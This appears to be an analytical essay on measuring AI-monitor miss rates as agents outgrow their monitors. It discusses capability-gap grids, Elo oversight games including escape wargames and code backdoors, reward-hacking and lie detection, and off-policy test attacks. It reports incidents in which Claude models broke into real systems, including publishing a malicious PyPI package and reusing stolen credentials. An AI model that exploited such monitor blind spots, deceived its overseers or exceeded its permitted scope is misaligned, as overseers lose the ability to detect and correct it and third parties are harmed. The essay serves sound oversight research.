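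Having many attackers also helps less than it seems if they share the same limits. Suppose each of 300 red teams independently has a 1% chance of finding a particular weakness. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If there is also a 20% chance that the weakness is beyond every current model, the chance that nobody finds it rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24%, and even ten times as many red teams would only bring it down to 20%. An "off-the-shelf attacker" already exists by definition. Training against many of them makes the monitor better against the attacks they can produce, but it doesn't establish that they are at least as strong as a later model.

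Apollo Research has begun to test monitors that are already in use. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot on the monitor that decides whether Anthropic's coding agent may take an action. The pilot combined failures inserted into real sessions, fixed sets of test attacks, and attacks produced during the test. Anthropic adopted the resulting recommendations, but Apollo does not give a miss rate. Apollo expects to repeat such campaigns when a new version of a monitor appears or when models become riskier.

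Apollo's plan also depends on real agents not adapting to the monitor, so a developer following it has to keep the monitor's verdicts out of the agents' training.

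## How miss rates change with the capability gap

A strengthened red team gives evaluators one miss rate, for an attacker whose strength they can only guess at. Evaluators can also look for a trend by using existing models of very different ability. They can test weak and strong agents against weak and strong monitors and measure how the miss rate changes as the agent's lead over the monitor grows. A regular trend would be some evidence of how often monitors would miss attacks by more capable future agents.

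### Pairing many agents with many monitors

Evaluators choose several agents and several monitors, have each agent attempt the same harmful side tasks, and give every transcript to every monitor. The results form a grid in which each cell holds one monitor's miss rate on one agent. Running the agents is usually the slowest step, but each agent needs only one set of runs because the monitors all read the same transcripts. With ten agents and ten monitors, ten sets of runs fill 100 cells.

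To turn the grid into a curve, evaluators give each model an ability score c and plot the miss rate m against the gap, c_agent − c_monitor. This assumes that only the gap matters. A more general model lets the two abilities have different effects:

ln(m / (1 − m)) = a + b × c_agent − d × c_monitor

The capability gap alone predicts the miss rate only if b and d are equal. Suppose b is 1, d is 0.5, and the agent and the monitor both improve by two points. The gap stays the same, but a miss rate of 10% rises to 23%. A developer that upgraded its monitor every time it upgraded its agent would still see its miss rate rise. Evaluators can check for this by measuring miss rates for pairs of equally capable agents and monitors, from the weakest pair to the strongest.

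A full grid of 100 cells also contains less evidence than 100 independent measurements would, because each model appears in ten cells. If one agent happens to be careless, all ten monitors miss fewer of its attacks. A correlation across the grid rests on only 20 models, so evaluators should resample whole models when they calculate its uncertainty.

### METR's grid

METR's January 2026 prototype, SHUSHCAST, is a grid of this kind. It has six main tasks and nine side tasks, and its models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, including several from Anthropic and DeepSeek. Every monitor ran at a 5% false alarm rate.

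METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time. A task's length is how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Researchers test the model on tasks of many lengths, fit a curve of its success rate against the logarithm of task length, and find the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of one-hour tasks and on most five-minute ones.

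METR compared agents and monitors by the ratio of their time horizons, which corresponds to a gap on a logarithmic scale. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a monitor with a one-hour horizon have a ratio of 4, and so do a four-minute agent and a one-minute monitor, so the comparison treats the two pairs as equivalent.

When monitors could not see reasoning traces, those with longer time horizons caught a given agent more often, as expected, and agents with longer time horizons got more side tasks past a given monitor. The ratio of the two time horizons correlated with the rate of undetected success. METR had less data for monitors that could see reasoning, partly because it could use only main tasks that were already public, and those results were more complicated.

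The rate of undetected success also depends on how many side tasks the agent completes, so it can rise while the miss rate stays the same. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of the side tasks that each of two agents completes. If one agent completes 40% of its side tasks and the other completes 91%, as GPT-5 did, their rates of undetected success are 8% and 18%. The curve slopes upwards even though the stronger agent is no better at hiding. Refusals also affect the rate. Some agents refused certain side tasks, o3-pro far more often than the others, and a refusal lowers the rate of undetected success regardless of how well the monitor works. METR also published a grid that includes only successful runs, which removes the first effect and reduces the second. However, the finding about the ratio concerns undetected success.

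Overlong transcripts probably exaggerated the advantage of strong monitors. When a transcript was too long for a monitor to read, METR scored it as zero, so any attack in it counted as a miss. This happened in 23% of runs for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7% for DeepSeek R1, and under 4% for every other monitor. METR plans to split long transcripts into pieces, and says this might significantly change the trend for agents with visible reasoning, whose transcripts are the longest.

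Access to reasoning raised the average catch rate against GPT-5 by 28 percentage points, from 52% to 80%. The summary at the top of METR's post still gives an increase of more than 50 points, which matches the original figures of 30% and 88% that METR corrected in July 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the catch rate rose only from 72% to 78%. METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and monitors often caught Claude without them. The catch rates for both models are averages over weak and strong monitors, so they don't show how well a good monitor would do.

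METR warns that the task set is small and not very diverse. It found no convincing link between how long a task takes a person and how easily monitors detect it. However, in METR's earlier question-answering tests, published in October 2025, harder hidden tasks were easier to detect.

METR's other main warning is that elicitation was limited. METR did not optimise the agents for hiding side tasks, and only a small minority of runs contained an interesting attempt to hide one. If the strongest agents have the most unused skill at concealment, the measured curve is too flat at the top. The monitors could also have been prompted better, which would lower the whole curve. METR thinks better agents might change its conclusions about the trends. I would treat the grid more as a demonstration of the method than a measurement of the slope.

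### Elo ratings for attackers and monitors

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, describe the gap with a formula from chess. They call the attacker Houdini and the overseer Guard, and have models play both roles in games that imitate oversight. Every model gets two Elo ratings in each game, E_H for playing Houdini and E_G for playing Guard. The probability that the Guard wins is:

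P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

If the Guard and Houdini have equal ratings, the Guard's probability of winning, P, is 50%. If Houdini's rating is 200 points higher, P is 24%. At a gap of 400 points, the exponent is 1, so P = 1/(1 + 10), or about 9.1%, and at 800 points P is about 1%. Each additional 400 points divides the Guard's odds of winning by ten.

Those ratings measure skill at a single game, and a developer would like to predict the outcome from general ability. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They connect a model's general score g to its rating E in a game with three straight lines:

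- E = E₁ if g is below g₁.
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and g₂.
- E = E₂ if g is above g₂.

The first line is flat because the models are too weak to play the game, and a little more ability makes no difference. The last line is flat because the models already play as well as the game allows. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Between these two lines, each extra point of general ability adds α points of skill at the game.

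Suppose a Houdini and a Guard have equal general ability and equal ratings, and α is 1 for the Houdini and 0.5 for the Guard. If both gain 400 points of general ability, the gap in general ability stays at zero, but the Houdini's rating rises by 400 and the Guard's by only 200, so the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50% to 24%. If the Houdini has already reached its upper plateau, the same gain raises the Guard's chance from 50% to 76%.

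Engels and colleagues first tested the three-line model by having language models write programs that played a simple counting game against each other. Both plateaus appeared, though some weaker language models didn't fit well, possibly because Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect what people like in an answer.

### Four games with different slopes

The main experiments used four games. Their slopes differed a great deal.

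| Game | Houdini's aim | Guard's aim | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Guard's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers | Identify the hidden player | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Win an argument for an assigned answer | Judge which answer is correct | Roughly constant | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Hide harmful behaviour in a program | Spot it | Rises | Rises more slowly |
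| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | Roughly constant | Rises |

In three of the four games, general ability helped the Guard more than Houdini. The Debate results in the table come from one set of questions. Two other sets gave a similar pattern, but on a fourth neither side's rating changed much.

Backdoor Code, the game closest to agent monitoring, is the exception. Houdini modifies a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong output on an input Houdini has chosen, and the Guard reviews the modified code. Engels and colleagues found that more capable Houdinis won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those written by more capable models were no more likely to deceive the Guard. The steep slope therefore reflects skill at the harmful task, not at concealment. The same distinction appeared in the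 tests of GPT-5 and Astra.

The win rate in Backdoor Code also doesn't measure false alarms, because it counts only programs that contain a backdoor. A Guard that flagged every program would win every game. Some of the difference between Guards could come from how readily they flag programs, which a developer could change by moving a threshold.

Wargames is weaker evidence about real oversight. Each side sends a list of actions to a third model, which narrates what happens and decides after five rounds whether the AI escaped. A model that describes a good escape plan might not be able to carry it out. The models also used similar strategies regardless of ability, which may be why stronger models won no more often as Houdini.

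### The success rates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues estimate that when the overseen model is 400 points ahead in general ability, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. They did not measure these rates in games between models 400 points apart.

These predictions are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step. Adding steps makes each capability gap smaller but creates more chances to fail.

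Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability have equal ratings, and α is 1 for both. With a total gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points lowers the overall success rate to 5.8%, because each step succeeds 24% of the time and both must succeed. If the game instead favours the Guard by 400 points at equal ability, two steps are best for the same total gap. The overall success rate is 50% with one step, 57.7% with two and 55.7% with three. The published figures use the best number of steps for each game.

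The relatively good result for Debate is close to what a judge would achieve by guessing between the two answers. The gap of 400 points is also larger than any in the data. The 14 models had Chatbot Arena scores from 1,103 (a Llama model with 3 billion parameters) to 1,377 (a version of GPT-4o), so the largest possible gap was 274 points. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond that range without reaching a plateau.

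Engels and colleagues ran most of these games between February and April 2025. METR's grid has since covered models up to GPT-5, with agents that use real tools. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) applies the idea of mismatched models to negotiations and examines whether the stronger side exploits its weaker supervisor's limits. By mid-2026, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents in both grids were much weaker than these.

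### What a monitor knows to look for

A monitor can fail because nobody told it what to check, which a grid that sorts monitors by general ability doesn't show. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on a narrow monitoring task. A user of a shared service asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor has to decide whether the assistant's answer came from another customer's records. Nobody in this test is trying to hide anything, so it provides evidence about monitors but not about attackers.

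Xu controlled how much evidence each transcript contained. The total variation distance, TV, measures how different the transcripts with leaks are from those without. It is 0 if the two kinds have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. No monitor that reads a single transcript can have an average accuracy on the two kinds above ½ + ½TV. This is equivalent to:

miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV

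If TV is 0.3 and a developer accepts 5% false alarms, every monitor misses at least 65% of the leaks, however capable it is. The same inequality holds for attacks by agents. In a grid, the miss rate therefore stops falling at some point as monitors improve, because the transcripts contain nothing more to find. SHUSHCAST may have come close to this limit on some tasks. GPT-5 as a monitor caught nearly every successful run of the longer and clearer side tasks, but tended to miss side tasks that an agent could do mostly in its hidden reasoning.

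Most of the failures in Xu's test had a different cause. With TV at 1, every leaked detail was of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of an address, and a 20-line program classified all the transcripts correctly. The nine models averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu found no relation between a model's ability and how far it fell short (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71). With nine models, a rank correlation must be about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of ability.

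Instructions had a much clearer effect. Xu added one sentence asking whether the detail was the right kind for the request, and the average accuracy of seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to 100%. When TV was 0, the same sentence made no difference, as the inequality requires. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16 points, and general ability may account for some of them.

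In other tests, a single transcript contained no evidence, and Xu varied what else the monitor received. Monitors that also saw a second run of the same request, with other customers' data changed, averaged 65.8%. Adding a rule for comparing the two runs raised the average to 90.0%. When Xu gave monitors the rule but told them to imagine the second run, they scored 50.4%, no better than guessing.

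These results don't contradict METR's. A developer could reasonably expect a more capable monitor to be better at working out for itself what to check, and METR's wider range of models gave it a better chance of detecting a trend. But if every monitor in a grid has the same instructions, the curve partly reflects how well those instructions suit each model. Relying on Xu's average scores would also have given a developer a wrong forecast for every model. With the second run and the rule, average accuracy declined smoothly as transcripts became longer, but only two of the seven models declined, by up to 39 points, and the other five stayed level or improved.

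### Larger monitors and stronger agents

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, found that the capabilities of both the monitored model and the monitor affect how often reward hacking is missed. They trained eight small models on mathematics problems with a loophole that let them earn the reward without solving the problem. Three versions of Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, then monitored the models' reasoning traces.

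Larger monitors did better in every case, but the largest was only slightly better than the middle one, despite having five times as many parameters. Stronger agents were harder to catch, even though all of them were much smaller than the largest monitor. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' reasoning traces, which look more convincing as models improve.

Some of that trend could come from the scoring metric, F1, which combines the share of cheating that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. F1 depends on how common cheating is in the test set. A monitor with a 1% miss rate and a 1% false alarm rate has an F1 of 0.99 if half the responses are cheating, but only 0.66 if one in a hundred is. A stronger model can solve more of the problems honestly, which could leave fewer cases of cheating in its test set and lower a monitor's F1 even if its miss and false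 alarm rates stayed the same.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) avoids this problem by multiplying together the share of bad behaviour the monitor catches and the share of harmless behaviour it passes. In the example, the product is 0.98 in both cases. The paper describes the 13 evaluations that OpenAI used to compare monitors with and without access to reasoning traces, and gives two reasons why a model's name does not determine its place in a grid.

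A weak monitor gets better at overseeing a strong agent when it uses more computation on each transcript, and the gain is greater if the monitor can also read the agent's reasoning. Two teams using the same monitor at different settings could therefore report different curves of miss rate against capability gap.

A developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length and get about the same ability. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model is easier to monitor, though it uses more computation overall. Because the gap in ability between agent and monitor is about the same in both cases, this is the clearest evidence that the gap can't fully explain miss rates.

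Changing the detection method can also help more than enlarging the monitor. Wang and colleagues tested a method that cuts a model's reasoning trace short at several points and checks how early the model can earn the reward. A cheating model can usually earn it early. On mathematics problems, this method scored more than 65% higher than the 72-billion-parameter monitor.

### A detector that grows with the agent

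An agent can become more capable than the monitors in these grids because they are separate models. A probe works on activations, so a developer can build it on the agent's own model and get a better detector whenever that model improves. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to such a detector as models get larger.

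The experiments simulate a training process in which reviewers compare a truthful and a deceptive response to the same question. A probe flags responses that look deceptive. An expensive reviewer, who usually prefers the truth, scores the flagged responses, and a cheap reviewer, who usually prefers a plausible lie, scores the rest. The model then trains on the reviewers' preferences, which reward it for lies that the probe doesn't catch.

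Undetected deception could become more or less common as models get larger. Probes separate honest and deceptive responses more cleanly on larger models, but larger models may also learn the weaknesses of the probe and the cheap reviewer more accurately. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and controlled the training so that each model moved about equally far from its starting point. They set the probe to catch 99% of the deceptive responses in the training data. After training, 34% of the smallest model's responses were both deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% of the largest model's. Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters showed a similar but noisier trend.

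The 14% is a share of all responses, not just the deceptive ones, so it isn't a miss rate. It could fall because the probe catches more lies or because the model tells fewer. There was also no capability gap, since the probe used the original version of the same model. In a grid, these results would lie along the line where agent and monitor are equally capable. They are encouraging for that case, but they don't show what happens when an agent is more capable than the model behind its monitor.

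The trend also depends on good training data. When set to catch 90% of lies, the probes wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.9% from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probes on other datasets, the false alarm rate rose to 3.7–14% for Llama and 43–67% for Qwen. They acknowledge that the setting is somewhat contrived. The conversation always contains the information needed to spot the lie, so a monitor that reads the text would do better than the probes.

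### How the choice of ability measure changes the curve

METR measures ability by time horizon, Engels and colleagues by votes on a website, and Wang and Hollinsworth by number of parameters. These measures can rank the same models differently. Even when the ranking is the same, the spacing between models differs, which changes the shape of the curve of miss rate against capability gap. The following example shows four hypothetical agents tested with the same monitor.

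| Agent | Time horizon | Chatbot score | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 minute | 1,200 | 5% |
| B | 4 minutes | 1,300 | 10% |
| C | 16 minutes | 1,350 | 15% |
| D | 64 minutes | 1,370 | 20% |

The miss rate rises by five points each time the time horizon quadruples, so it follows a straight line when the horizon is plotted on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, the curve flattens, because the first five-point rise takes three extra minutes of time horizon and the last takes 48. Plotted against the chatbot score, the curve steepens, from 5 points per 100 points of score between A and B to 25 per 100 between C and D. Developers could therefore disagree about whether the problem is levelling off or accelerating, depending on which plot they use.

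Errors in the ability scores also make the curve look flatter than it is. Suppose the true gaps between agents and monitors have variance V, and each model's score has an independent error with variance s². The measured gap contains both models' errors, so the slope of a fitted straight line is on average V/(V + 2s²) times the true slope. If V is eight times s², the measured slope is on average four-fifths of the true one. The errors are probably largest for the newest models. METR reported in early 2026 that even its expanded set of time-horizon tasks was nearly saturated, meaning the best models completed almost all of them. Once a set of tasks is saturated, it can no longer distinguish a very capable model from an even more capable one.

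More fundamentally, none of these scores measures concealment. In an assessment published in mid-2026, METR found that agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary than at easily checked software work. If a later model became as good at stealth as at software work, it could evade monitors far more often than its time horizon would suggest.

The game-specific ratings of Engels and colleagues predict evasion better than general capability scores do, because they come directly from how often a model wins as an attacker. But a model has to play the game before it can be rated, so these ratings can't predict how a future model will do. General scores are often available soon after a model is finished.

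As a compromise, evaluators could test each new agent against one fixed reference monitor and use the miss rate to measure how good the agent is at concealment. This would work if an agent that is good at evading one monitor is equally good at evading others. The AISI tests of a former OpenAI monitor give a reason to doubt this. In one setting, the agent evaded the Qwen and GPT-5.4 monitors about equally often, but in the other it evaded Qwen far more often.

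## Whether test attacks resemble real ones

Even if evaluators had a model as capable as the attacker they worry about, they would still have to get it to attack, usually by telling it to. A misaligned agent would act unprompted, during real work, and towards a goal that evaluators hadn't chosen. Its transcripts might look different to a monitor, in which case the miss rate on staged attacks would be wrong for real ones, even with no capability gap.

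### On-policy and off-policy attacks

In machine learning, a policy is the rule a model uses to choose its next action, given everything it has seen so far. On-policy data is what the deployed model itself does under its real instructions. Off-policy data is everything else, including transcripts from a model with different instructions or extra training, and transcripts edited afterwards. Data can be off-policy even when it comes from the same model. In the basic prompting tests by Griffin and colleagues, the attacker was the agent itself with unchanged weights, but it had attack instructions that no deployed agent would receive. All four kinds of attack they tested were off-policy.

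Evaluators use off-policy attacks because on-policy ones are rare. If an agent does something seriously harmful in one run out of 100,000, collecting 100 examples takes about ten million runs. Someone also has to find those examples, probably with the help of a monitor, which can overlook the same attacks the evaluation is meant to check whether it misses. Developers also try to provoke such behaviour before release, so a model that passes their tests has, almost by definition, shown them little of it.

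Let p(x) be the probability of transcript x among the agent's real harmful runs, q(x) its probability among the test attacks, and f(x) the probability that the monitor flags it. The real miss rate is the sum of p(x)(1 − f(x)) over all transcripts, and the measured miss rate is the sum of q(x)(1 − f(x)). The two rates differ by at most the total variation distance between p and q, the measure Xu used for data leaks. If that distance is 0.1 and the measured miss rate is 2%, the real miss rate is at most 12%.

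The distance is probably close to 1. Griffin and colleagues warn that their transcripts "may be arbitrarily unlikely" for the agent under its deployment instructions, and at a distance of 1 the formula allows any miss rate. The test could still be useful, because two sets with no transcripts in common can be equally easy to catch, but evaluators need a separate reason to think they are.

### Three mismatches

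Griffin and colleagues identify three mismatches between test attacks and real ones, and their experiments concentrate on one of them, off-policy generation.

Evaluators also stage attacks in isolated settings to prevent real harm, and these settings may look little like the place where the agent will work. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that their two settings lack realism and variety. They suggest that later tests vary the length of transcripts, let an agent's changes persist between runs, and include the summaries agents write when their full history no longer fits.

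The remaining mismatch comes from the harmful task. Evaluators choose it in advance and count only the runs that complete it. Real dangerous behaviour may not match any task they chose, and an attempt that fails at its goal can still do damage.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. For example, if an agent sabotaged its work in a test environment without any prompting, the attack would be on-policy but still in the wrong environment.

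### Traces of the test set-up

The mismatches matter because a monitor can react to them. For example, the phrase "side task" can carry over from the attack instructions into an agent's reasoning, and monitors often quote it when they explain why they flagged a transcript. Hiding the reasoning trace doesn't fully solve this, because agents also put the phrase in code comments and variable names. An agent may also describe its action in the evaluators' own terms for the harm, which no real attacker would choose. Griffin and colleagues point out that evaluators can ban particular words but would find it much harder to remove every sign of the attack instructions.

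These traces make attacks easier to catch and so lower the measured miss rate, but other traces raise it. Because the monitor doesn't see the attack instructions, an agent following them can appear to be obeying an order that nobody gave. Griffin and colleagues saw monitors excuse some of these attacks as honest mistakes. That finding is useful for judging the monitor only if agents make mistakes of this kind in real use.

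The two effects can cancel out. Suppose a monitor would miss 10 of 100 attacks if they contained no traces of the test. In the test, it catches six of those ten because of telltale phrases, but misses six others that it would have caught, because they now look like mistakes. The measured miss rate is still 10%. If the evaluators then remove the telltale phrases, which are the traces they know about, the measured rate rises to 16% and the estimate gets worse. Nobody has measured how large these effects are in real tests or which is usually larger.

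### An incident that no published test had anticipated

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the worst, Anthropic had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, a website from which programmers download most shared Python code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's live database.

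Throughout the run, the model's reasoning described its surroundings as simulated, despite extensive evidence that they were real. Anthropic later gave the transcript to part of its offline monitoring, a version of Claude with written instructions followed by a second filter. As mentioned earlier, the monitoring flagged about 1% of actions with the reasoning trace and about 50% without it. With the trace included, the monitor treated the activity as permitted.

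The run contained nearly 1,900 actions, so flagging 1% of them would produce about 19 flags. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate per action would raise about as many on a harmless run of the same length. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring would probably not have flagged the incident.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't always help, as the other two incidents Anthropic tested show. The table also includes auto mode, the coding-agent monitor that Apollo Research tested.

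| Incident | Offline monitoring | Actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions with reasoning, about 50% without | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | 55% |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model put the harm into words | 7% |

For the internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing when it was given only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. A developer that responded to the Mythos 5 incident by removing reasoning traces from the monitor's input would have missed this case. It could run the monitor with and without the traces and act on a flag from either run, but then it would have to review the false alarms from both.

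The incidents differ from staged attacks in two other ways. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything or evade oversight, whereas a red team's attacks aim to do so. The models also kept working on the exercise they had been given throughout and had no separate harmful task, so the usual design of one main task and one side task doesn't cover what happened.

Griffin and colleagues know of no published attack generator that produced this form of reasoning and no monitor test that found the failure. Anthropic hadn't anticipated it in its own checks before release either. The company had never tried a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

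The 1% figure comes from one transcript of a model that did unusually badly in Anthropic's later tests, so it can't show how common the problem is. There is some evidence that the problem isn't confined to that transcript. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated that evaluation in simulation. The model again frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and models from other companies gave similar results. The investigators warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. Evaluators can now include it in their tests because an accident revealed it.

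### What a legitimacy argument has to contain

A legitimacy argument is an explicit argument for why results on test attacks support a particular conclusion about real use. Griffin and colleagues, who use the term, observe that developers rarely spell one out. A common one is that a strengthened red team gives an upper bound.

The argument is necessary whatever the results. If miss rates differ widely between attacks, as in the AISI tests, a developer that wants to report a low one has to explain why the high ones don't count. If the rates are all similar, it still has to explain why an untried attack would not have given a different one.

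A developer might claim that, during six months of internal coding work, a monitor will miss at most 5% of the transcripts in which an agent does something seriously harmful. A complete argument for this claim would contain at least the following, with figures invented for illustration.

1. The claim applies to one version of the agent, with its instructions and tools, and to one version of the monitor at one threshold. It lapses if any of these changes.
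2. The highest miss rate for any kind of attack was 2%, with an interval that ends at 4% after allowing for shared tasks. The developer lists every attack it tried, including the failures.
3. Attacks made under attack instructions are about as easy to catch as the agent's unprompted misbehaviour. The developer checked this on minor misbehaviour, such as exceeding permissions, which is common enough to compare with a staged version.
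4. The test environment makes little difference. On harmless work of the same length, the monitor's scores are similar in the test and in real use, and the agent doesn't treat the two differently.
5. The harmful tasks cover the ways in which this agent could do serious harm, including harm done in pursuit of its assigned work. The monitor did equally well on types of harm that the developer left out while building it.
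6. The developer excluded a result only for reasons it had written down before it saw the result.
7. Everything the test left out, such as untried attacks, adds no more than the one percentage point between 4% and 5%.
8. The developer names the evidence that would refute the claim. If the real miss rate were 5%, the monitor would miss three or more of the first ten incidents only about 1% of the time, so three misses would be good grounds for withdrawing it.

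A developer could do most of this today with enough care, but steps 3, 5 and 7 are much harder. Minor misbehaviour may be a poor guide to serious misbehaviour, and a list of harms will leave out any that nobody thought of.

Step 7 requires almost all real harmful transcripts to resemble something in the test. Let u be the share that don't. The monitor misses at most 4% of the familiar transcripts, but it might miss all the unfamiliar ones, so the real miss rate could be as high as 0.04(1 − u) + u. To keep this below 5%, u can't exceed about 1%. If u is 20%, the miss rate could reach 23%. An argument for the 5% figure needs evidence that almost no real attack would surprise the evaluators, and the Mythos 5 incident surprised everyone. Griffin and colleagues call strong legitimacy arguments an open problem, and it's hard to see how a developer could currently support a claim this precise.

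### Replaying recorded incidents

Evaluators could avoid much of this argument by giving a monitor the original transcript of a real incident and checking whether it flags the harm, as Anthropic did. This removes all three mismatches for the model involved, because that model acted under its real instructions and in the environment where the harm happened, and nobody chose the harm for it.

Using past incidents doesn't make tests realistic for the next model. Griffin and colleagues note that behaviour that was on-policy for an earlier model is off-policy for a new one. Past incidents also come from weaker models, which may have been easier to monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

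The recorded incidents are also only the ones somebody noticed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on 21 July, and by 30 July Anthropic had found three in a search of roughly 141,000 of its old transcripts. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which was found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, but the first stage of this search looked for signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed other kinds of harm.

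This selection can make a monitor look far better than it is. Suppose 100 real incidents have occurred, 60 conspicuous and 40 subtle. People notice 90% of the conspicuous ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so 54 conspicuous and 4 subtle incidents are recorded. If a monitor misses 5% of conspicuous incidents and 50% of subtle ones, its miss rate is 23% over all 100 incidents but about 8% over the 58 recorded ones.

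There are also few records. Anthropic's four incidents consist of seven runs, four of which attacked the same target. The nine runs in AISI's incident all came from one model in one evaluation. The records may be inaccurate too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the commands and outputs in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done.

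Good results on replayed incidents can also be misleading. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but the company had recently built them to detect escapes from test environments. The result is a useful check that the fix works, but little evidence that the monitors would catch behaviour nobody had anticipated. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also did well, flagging more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts tested. However, they also reacted to the instructions for the exercise before the model had done anything, and Anthropic doesn't use them in such exercises because they flag so much.

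Evaluators can try to update an old incident by letting a newer model take over partway through. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 5 take over at points just before the harmful actions, it declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in the internal research model's. However, the earlier model's actions stay in the transcript and strongly affect what the new model does. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope into the Mythos 5 transcript, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but only 40% if three turns of its own activity followed.

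Starting from scratch in a simulated copy of the incident removes the inherited actions, but the environment is again not the real one. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. This time it was right, so there would have been some reason for a monitor to excuse the behaviour.

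### Planting failures in real transcripts

Apollo Research inserts failures into transcripts of real coding agents, so evaluators can create as many examples as they want. The rest of each transcript is real, which removes most of the mismatch between test and real environments. Evaluators also know exactly where the failure is, so they can check whether the monitor found it or flagged the transcript for some other reason.

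*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) uses a similar method in a benchmark called AgentMonBench. One part contains software changes that depart from the documented behaviour but still pass the existing tests. The monitor can't detect this from the test results, so it has to compare the changes with the documentation.

Planted failures are still off-policy, and someone still has to choose them. The rest of the transcript also comes from an agent doing honest work. A real attacker might have prepared for the harmful step hours earlier and adjusted its later work to fit, but a transcript with a planted failure shows none of this unless the editor adds it. The monitor may also detect the edit itself. To check for this, evaluators can have the same editor make harmless changes of similar size to other transcripts. If the monitor flags these more often than untouched transcripts, some of its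 apparent success comes from detecting edits.

Another part of AgentMonBench uses real sessions in which people worked with coding agents, with no planted problems. Each user's later feedback is used to identify a decision that the user should have checked, and the monitor sees only what came before that feedback. These decisions are on-policy for the agents that made them. But they include only problems that a user noticed and commented on, and a decision worth checking is usually very different from a serious attack.

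### Lies that models tell under pressure

Deception is common enough that researchers can collect examples instead of writing them. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* to test a popular explanation for why lie detectors fail on new data. The explanation is that the detectors learned the wrong features because they were trained on off-policy lies, such as scripted ones or those told by models trained to deceive.

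The researchers first asked an open model a question neutrally to find out what it believed. Then they asked again under pressure, for example by giving the model a role in which the truth would be awkward. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 judged whether the second was a lie. The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. Most of the lies came from models that nobody had trained or told to lie, but the debate settings did tell models to lie, and the researchers added some existing off-policy data.

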